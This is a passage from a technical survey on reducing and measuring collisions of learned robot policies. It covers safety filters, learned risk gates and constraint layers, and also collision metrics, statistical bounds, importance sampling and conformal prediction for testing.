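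Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an example of the timing problem. It describes ATACOM, a method that restricts a policy to movements along the surface where the constraints hold exactly. On a sphere with a radius of 1 m, a straight 10 cm step along a tangent ends 5 mm above the surface, and such errors add up. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface. Small violations remained in simulated air hockey, but controlling the robot more frequently can reduce them.

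ATACOM also protects only one step at a time when other agents are involved. Robohub compares this to prey that can dodge each predator while the group slowly traps it.

### When no action meets the rule

A filter that finds no permitted action still has to send the robot some command. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, compared a hard filter with one that could relax its constraints. Three simulated agents had to reach separate targets without colliding. A small network for each constraint predicted how the agents' accelerations would change it, and the filter then found the nearest set of actions that met all the constraints. The soft version solved

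$$\min_{u,\,\epsilon\ge 0}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_j \epsilon_j ,$$

where the slack $\epsilon_j$ is the amount by which constraint $j$ gives way. This linear penalty is exact if $\rho$ is large enough. For instance, if the limit is 0.2 m/s and the policy proposes 1 m/s, $\rho$ has to be at least 1.6. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used 1,000.

With safe starting positions and no disturbances, neither filter allowed any collisions. The difference appeared when the agents started in unsafe positions or random disturbances moved them after each step. The table gives average collisions over 8,000 training episodes:

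| Filter | Unsafe starts | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174,267 | 194,844 |
| Hard | 27,210 | 112,190 |
| Soft | 3,977 | 3,899 |

The hard-constrained problem had no solution at some point in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of those with disturbances. The filter could not correct the agents' proposed actions at those moments, which explains much of the gap. A hard filter with a good backup controller might have done far better, so the experiment doesn't show that soft constraints are safer in general.

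The soft filter also lowered the average reward with unsafe starts, to −136, compared with −84 with the hard filter and −94 with none. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues play this down, saying that the filters didn't reduce the agents' ability to reach their targets.

A designer who adds slack must decide which constraint to relax. For the robot between the wall and the person, every speed from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s has the same total slack of 0.3. With equal weights, the filter picks the speed in that range closest to the policy's proposal. A sufficiently larger weight on the person's constraint makes it pick 0.5 m/s, which reduces clearance at the wall.

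### Training with or without the filter

A designer can add a filter to a finished policy or include it during training. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated drone flying through mazes. The policy proposed an acceleration based on laser range readings, the drone's velocity and a waypoint. It was trained to imitate an expert controller that had access to the map.

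A planner covered the route with overlapping ellipsoids in position and velocity, and the barrier condition kept the drone inside the current ellipsoid. The safety layer started from the centre of the ellipse of permitted accelerations and moved towards the policy's proposed acceleration in ten steps, each sized to stay inside the ellipse. The resulting action was therefore always permitted, though not always the permitted action nearest to the proposal. In the model, a further limit on velocity kept the drone's whole path between control steps inside the mapped free space.

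When the layer is part of training, the loss compares the corrected action with the expert's, which can leave the policy without a gradient. For example, if a filter caps speed at 0.6 m/s, proposals of 0.8 and 3 m/s both become 0.6 and receive the same loss. Findeisen and colleagues therefore added a second term, with a weight of 0.1, that compared the policy's proposal with the expert's action.

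They tested each version on 108 flights through six new mazes. The table gives the number of flights that reached the goal:

| Training examples | Trained with layer | Layer added afterwards | Never had layer | Trained with layer, then bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 | 54 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 | 72 |

With 10,000 examples, training with the layer was clearly better than adding it afterwards. In one stall, the layer added after training stopped the drone before a bend. The laser readings then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The policy trained with the layer proposed a different sideways acceleration, which left enough forward acceleration for the drone to continue.

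The order reversed with more data, but this could be chance. Each maze had six starting states and three trained policies, and every count in the table is a multiple of six. This suggests that all six starts in a maze usually had the same outcome. If so, the results are closer to 17 against 10 successes out of 18 with 10,000 examples, and 15 against 17 with 20,000.

The policies trained with the layer came to depend on it. Without it, they reached fewer goals than policies that had never had it, and with 10,000 training examples, six of their flights hit a wall. Those were the only wall contacts in this test, so the test provides little evidence about collisions. In 72 other mazes, the policy trained on 10,000 examples without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all of these contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal.

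The layer also worked with policies that had barely learned anything. Before training, every unfiltered flight hit a wall. No filtered flight did, but none reached the goal. Even after training on all the data, the layer changed about two-fifths of the proposals. Many of those changes were probably unnecessary, because the ellipses exclude some safe motions.

The guarantee covers only the motion the model predicts. When a simulated gust hit the drone, it left its ellipsoid on some flights even though every acceleration was permitted. Findeisen and colleagues haven't yet flown a real drone with the layer.

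### A learned gate for two-armed robots

Some filters use a learned risk estimate in place of a barrier. In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) trained a network to predict whether a two-armed robot's next 16 actions would make its arms hit each other or an object they were holding. The network takes in camera images, the arms' positions and the planned actions.

If the predicted risk is above 85%, a gate blocks the action. The robot then searches for short movements that lower the risk, and returns to the policy once the risk has stayed at or below 30% for several steps. When the risk is between 30% and 85%, the arms slow down; at 50%, for example, they move at 41% of the proposed speed. Liu and colleagues also retrained the policy to favour low-risk actions.

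They added these parts one at a time to RDT-1B, an existing two-armed policy, and ran 30 trials on each of five real tasks:

| Version | Collisions | Success | Blocked runs that recovered and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62% | 40% | – |
| Gate | 42% | 46% | 31% |
| Gate and recovery | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| Policy retraining also added | 29% | 53% | 70% |
| Full system | 25% | 56% | 82% |

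The full system also predicts clearance and time to collision, which help the robot choose a way out. The gate alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in collisions, but most of the runs it blocked never finished. Using one threshold for both stopping and restarting raised the share of blocked steps from 10% to 22%, because the gate kept switching on and off.

This gate can veto an action, but a quarter of runs still had a collision, so in practice it is a soft safeguard. It can also block safe actions. In one run, the robot had to bring its arms close together to remove a pen cap, and the gate stopped it, so the task failed. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds separately for each task.

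### A constraint inside the network

POLICEd RL, the method that makes a policy affine in a buffer zone before a flat boundary, needs neither a filter at run time nor equations for the robot's motion. Suppose the rule is $Cx \le b$ for a state $x$, and the buffer covers the states where $Cx$ is between $b - r$ and $b$. Let $e$ be the largest error, anywhere in the buffer, from treating the robot's motion towards the boundary as affine. Bouvier and colleagues require that at every corner of the buffer,

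$$C\dot x \le -2e .$$

Half of this allowance covers the error at the corner itself, so the affine approximation moves away from the boundary at a speed of at least $e$ there. Any other point in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, so the approximation also retreats at $e$ or more there. The robot's real motion can differ from the approximation by up to $e$, so at worst the robot moves parallel to the boundary. If $e$ is 0.05 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.1 m/s at every corner.

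Training adds an extra bias to each layer to make the network affine in the buffer, which doesn't slow the network down afterwards. Designers can estimate $e$ from simulator data, but the guarantee holds only if the estimate isn't too low. An estimate that is much too high makes the policy harder to train.

With discrete time steps, the buffer also has to be wider than the robot's longest step towards the boundary, which is 10 cm for a robot that moves at up to 1 m/s and takes ten actions per second. The number of corners can also grow quickly with the number of dimensions. A box-shaped buffer has 128 corners in seven dimensions and 16,384 in 14.

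The theorem covers one flat boundary, which could describe a wall but not a post in the middle of a room. It also assumes that the policy receives the robot's state, not camera images.

### Choosing a soft term, a filter or both

Kushwaha and Biron list preferences and training in simulation among the uses for soft constraints. A soft term may also be the only option if the policy works from images and nothing else on the robot measures where the obstacles are.

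A filter is the better choice when a collision would do serious harm, the robot measures clearance reliably, and it always has a safe action such as braking. If disturbances can make the rule impossible to meet, the filter needs slack or a backup controller. A filter also suits a policy that nobody can retrain, though the designer should check for stalls as well as collisions.

Using both makes sense for a robot that has to work near obstacles all day. The soft term teaches the policy to go around them, so the filter has to step in less often. One option is to penalise the policy for the size of each correction:

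$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert u^* - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 .$$

As future work, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues proposed a reward based on the filter's interventions, hoping the policy could eventually run without the filter. The drone's results with its layer bypassed are a reason to test such a policy without the filter before relying on it.

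## Measuring the collisions that remain

Every method so far either allows some collisions or gives a guarantee that depends on a correct model of the robot and its surroundings. The finished system therefore still needs a test that counts its collisions. The result depends on what counts as a collision, how many runs the test includes and where its situations come from.

### What to count

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 runs of 100 m, each lasting five minutes, and collides 20 times. Its collision rate is 0.02 per run, 0.2 per kilometre or 0.24 per hour. Policies can rank differently on these measures because long pauses lower the rate per hour but not per kilometre, and giving up halfway lowers the rate per run.

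Collision rates per time step are harder to interpret than rates per run. *BayesFP* (2026) reports rates per run for some policies but per time step for π0.5, because π0.5 collided so often. If each run has 200 steps, a rate of 2% per step could mean that the robot is in contact throughout one run in 50, or that it touches something for four steps in every run.

Minimum clearance is the smallest signed distance during a run. It shows the difference between a policy that always stays at least 20 cm away and one that often passes within 1 cm, even if neither collided in the test. An average across runs can hide the dangerous ones, so it helps to report a low percentile as well.

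Impact speed is the robot's speed relative to the obstacle at contact. Kinetic energy grows with the square of this speed, so a contact at 1 m/s involves 100 times as much energy as one at 0.1 m/s.

Success without collision counts a run as a success only if the robot finished its task and touched nothing it shouldn't have. A policy can't score well by hitting things while finishing the task or by standing still.

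### Successful runs with collisions

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published policies that navigate simulated houses by following spoken-style directions, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 m of its goal. The simulator records a collision when it shortens a forward step to keep the robot inside the walkable area.

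One experiment added a guard to a policy called ETP-R1, without retraining it. The guard has two parts. The stall guard remembers where a forward step failed and forbids the same step from the same place. The depth guard forbids a step if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of it. Each version made the same 1,839 runs:

| Version | Success | Success without collision | Collision steps per run | Collision events per run |
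|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 | 2.60 |
| Stall guard | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 | 3.51 |
| Depth guard | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 | 2.05 |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 | 2.65 |

With the stall guard, the success rate rose by seven points, but about half of the successful runs still included a collision. The stall guard acts only after the robot has hit something, so it can help the robot get away but can't prevent the first collision.

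The last two columns show that the unit matters too. A collision event is an unbroken series of collision steps. The stall guard cut collision steps by three-quarters but increased events by a third, because it split long presses against a wall into several short contacts.

Simulator settings had an even larger effect. Most published results for this kind of navigation come from simulations where the robot slides along any wall it hits. When Pham and colleagues made walls stop the robot, as in the table above, ETP-R1's success rate fell from 64.6% to 50.5%, and the success rate of another policy, OmniNav, fell from 67.5% to 31.4%. With sliding, OmniNav had the highest success rate of the six policies, but 56.8% of its successful runs included a collision, which was also the highest share.

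Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move. When sliding was allowed, this method missed the collisions in 78–88% of the runs that had any, because a sliding robot keeps moving.

The benchmark doesn't measure force or impact speed, so it counts a brush against a door frame the same as a full-speed crash. Its houses also contain no moving people. It therefore measures how often these policies touch things, but not how much harm they would do.

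### How much a clean record proves

If a policy collides with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collision rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation is the rule of three. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$.

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
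|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one team makes 50 runs per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. That many runs can show large differences in task success, but even 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of about one collision every 18 runs.

To show that it collides in at most one in a million runs, a policy needs to complete 3 million runs without a collision. At 20 seconds each, they take nearly two years of non-stop testing. A single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. The policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it collides on average once in 2 million runs, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million without a collision. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle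 Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that demonstrating safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions.

When a test does produce collisions, a confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0 or 1, where the usual "plus or minus" approximation is unreliable. For $k$ collisions in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

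$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Fishman and colleagues reported a collision rate of 0.89% (16 in 1,800), for which the interval is roughly 0.5% to 1.4%. The version without a collision loss had 38 collisions, for which the interval is 1.5% to 2.9%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the difference. But they don't cover variation between training runs, and a second network trained the same way might have a different rate.

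When no run fails, a two-sided interval is slightly wider than the rule of three. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate for 20 successes in 20 runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. Designers should say which bound they report.

These formulas all require independent runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial robot benchmark that doesn't reset the scene between jobs, points out that each job depends on the state the earlier ones left behind. The whole run therefore has to count as one observation unless the analysis accounts for the dependence. Shared surroundings also reduce the effective sample size. If 1,800 collision-free runs took place in 18 kitchens, and a policy tends either to cope with a kitchen or not, the sample size for a claim about new kitchens is closer to 18. The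 upper bound on the share of kitchens where the policy fails is then 15%.

### Closed-loop tests

These counts have to come from closed-loop tests, because open-loop error can favour a policy that collides more, as it did with ChauffeurNet.

A closed-loop test in simulation relies on the simulator's physics, sensor images and other road users resembling the real ones, which real runs can check. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones and get a valid confidence interval, assuming that the test environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

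Suppose a policy collides in 2% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The designer recreates 100 of them with a real robot, which collides five times where the simulated one collided twice. Adding the difference of three percentage points to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 5%. If the simulator is poor at predicting which real runs end in a collision, though, most of the uncertainty in this estimate still comes from having only 100 real runs.

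### Searching for failures

Ordinary test runs waste most of their time on easy situations. A stress test deliberately changes the situation, for example by delaying a pedestrian's first step, lowering the floor's friction or adding noise to the camera. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

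To find any failure, a program can search for the disturbance that makes the minimum clearance as small as possible. The disturbances need realistic limits, because a program that can move a pedestrian at any speed will find a collision that no policy could avoid. Searching for the most likely failure addresses this problem by taking into account how probable each disturbance is.

A search for failures doesn't measure the collision rate in ordinary use, because it targets situations likely to cause collisions. If a search finds 30 collisions in 1,000 attempts, the rate in ordinary use could be far below 3%. A search that finds none doesn't prove the policy is safe, since it may have missed the dangerous situations.

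### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If a situation $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in use and $q(s)$ in the test, the estimated collision rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ collides}\}.$$

Suppose a robot collides in 10% of runs on a wet floor and never on a dry one, and one run in 1,000 takes place on a wet floor. The true collision rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no collisions. If the designer wets the floor in half of the test runs, 1,000 runs produce about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about half a million runs for the same precision.

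The method assumes that the designer knows how common each situation is. If wet floors are ten times as common as assumed, the true rate is about ten times the estimate. The method also needs $q(s) > 0$ wherever a collision is possible. Even then, one collision in a rarely tested situation can change the estimate a lot. In the example, a dry-floor run has a weight of about 2, so a single dry-floor collision would raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%.

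In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a complete driving system on a simulated motorway. Their program gradually learned which traffic situations led to dangerously short times to collision, and produced 2–20 times as many such situations as ordinary sampling. They modelled the normal behaviour of other drivers from recorded traffic, and warn that the estimated probability is meaningful only if this model is sound.

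*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers much rarer failures, testing a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Failures included falls and stalls as well as hard contacts. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in 120,000 runs, while sampling terrain that a network rated as risky produced at least 681. The weighted estimate for the improved policy was about 1.5 failures per 10,000 runs.

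Uneven weights reduce the effective number of trials. He and colleagues also ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. They calculated the effective sample size as $(\sum_i W_i)^2/\sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is the weight of trial $i$, and got about 12. The failure rate was 11.2% (interval 6.2–16.7%) for the original policy and 3.7% (interval 1.3–6.6%) for the improved one.

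A program that learns where to sample can also miss a kind of failure completely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested this on a problem with three separate failure regions. One sampler didn't find the third region, so its estimate was biased, and no collision in the test data would have revealed the mistake.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) estimates a rare probability in stages. For example, if 10% of runs come within 1 m of another car, 10% of those come within 0.5 m, and 10% of those end in contact, the collision rate is $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the program can restart copies of the closest runs instead of waiting for new runs to get that close. This works well if near misses lead to collisions, but if most collisions come from runs that looked safe until the last moment,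 the program discards those runs early.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to limit the next one. Suppose a designer records, over 99 runs, how far the true clearance fell short of the predicted clearance. If the next run's shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, then

$$\Pr\big(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{N+1},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $N$ recorded values and there are no ties. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives this as the starting point of the method. With 99 runs, there is a 95% chance that the next shortfall is at most the 95th smallest. If that value is 4 cm, a predicted clearance of more than 4 cm is enough to avoid contact whenever the bound holds.

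The method works with any network and any distribution of errors, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that robot data often break this assumption because successive decisions depend on each other and surroundings change over time. The extra 4 cm can also break it by sending the robot along new routes where its predictions are worse.

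The 95% is also an average over situations. If a tenth of the runs go through doorways, the bound could hold in only 59% of those runs and 99% of the others. Calibrating separately for doorways fixes this but requires enough doorway runs.

Even when the chance of error in each prediction is bounded, the errors can add up to a sizeable risk. The guarantee in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* multiplies the probabilities for all the spheres that cover the arm. For an arm with seven joints and a 1% chance of error per sphere, the guaranteed probability is $0.99^8$, or 92%, for one short interval of motion.

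A designer can also use the method to decide when to block a policy. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) did this for a diffusion policy that could spill a bottle. It set a threshold on predicted risk so that, if the trajectories are exchangeable, the chance of accepting a planned motion that causes a spill is at most a chosen $\alpha$. With $N$ calibration runs, the method can't give a useful threshold for an $\alpha$ below $1/(N+1)$, so an $\alpha$ of one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs.

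### Finding out why a policy still collides

A designer can't tell what to change from a collision rate alone. To find out, they need a full record of some failed runs, including what the policy observed, and preferably a simulator that can restart from any moment. The checks below start with the penalty or loss, because increasing its weight or adding data won't help if it is zero during a crash.

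1. Recompute the collision cost along the failed run, using true positions and much shorter time steps than in training. If it stays at zero through the contact, correct the formula or the model of the robot's shape. A cable may be missing from the model, for example. If the cost appears only with the shorter steps, check more often or use swept volumes.

2. See whether the cost was active before contact, and whether it was large enough to matter. If it became positive only at contact, widen the margin. If it was positive for some time, compare the full objective for the failed motion with that for a safe detour. Suppose the detour loses 3 points of task reward and the collision costs 2. The policy did what the objective rewards, so the weight has to rise by more than half. If the detour already scores better, the weight is high enough and training failed to find the better motion.

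3. Restart from earlier and earlier moments, and try the strongest braking or a planner with a complete map. This finds the last moment at which an escape still worked. If the cost became positive only after that, the state was already irrecoverable. The cost then needs to include stopping distance, or the policy needs a longer planning horizon. A planner can miss an escape, so try more than one.

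4. Compare the policy's observation with the true scene. If the obstacle was missing or in the wrong place, improve the sensors, let the policy remember what it saw earlier, or slow the robot where its view is blocked. Pham and colleagues measured how much perception mattered for their guard by giving it the simulator's own map. ETP-R1's rate of success without collision rose from 39.2% to 61.3%, although the escape movements stayed the same.

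5. Search the training data for similar states, and count how many had a positive collision cost. If there are few, add more, including recoveries and blocked targets. The higher collision rate of Motion Policy Networks on another planner's problems is a sign of this kind of gap. If there are plenty and the policy still collides, try longer training or a larger network, and use a safety filter if the robot can measure clearance reliably.

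One run can fail several of these checks, and fixing the first may expose the next.

The repaired policy needs testing on new runs, because the old failures guided the repair. Small improvements are hard to confirm. If a repair removes 4 of the 16 collisions in 1,800 runs, the rate falls from 0.89% to 0.67%, and reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 25,000 independent runs per policy. Running both versions on the same new scenes can reduce that number, because the designer can then count only the scenes where the outcome changed. In a paired comparison by Pham and colleagues, adding the full guard to ETP-R1 turned 173 failed runs into successes and 46 successful runs into failures.
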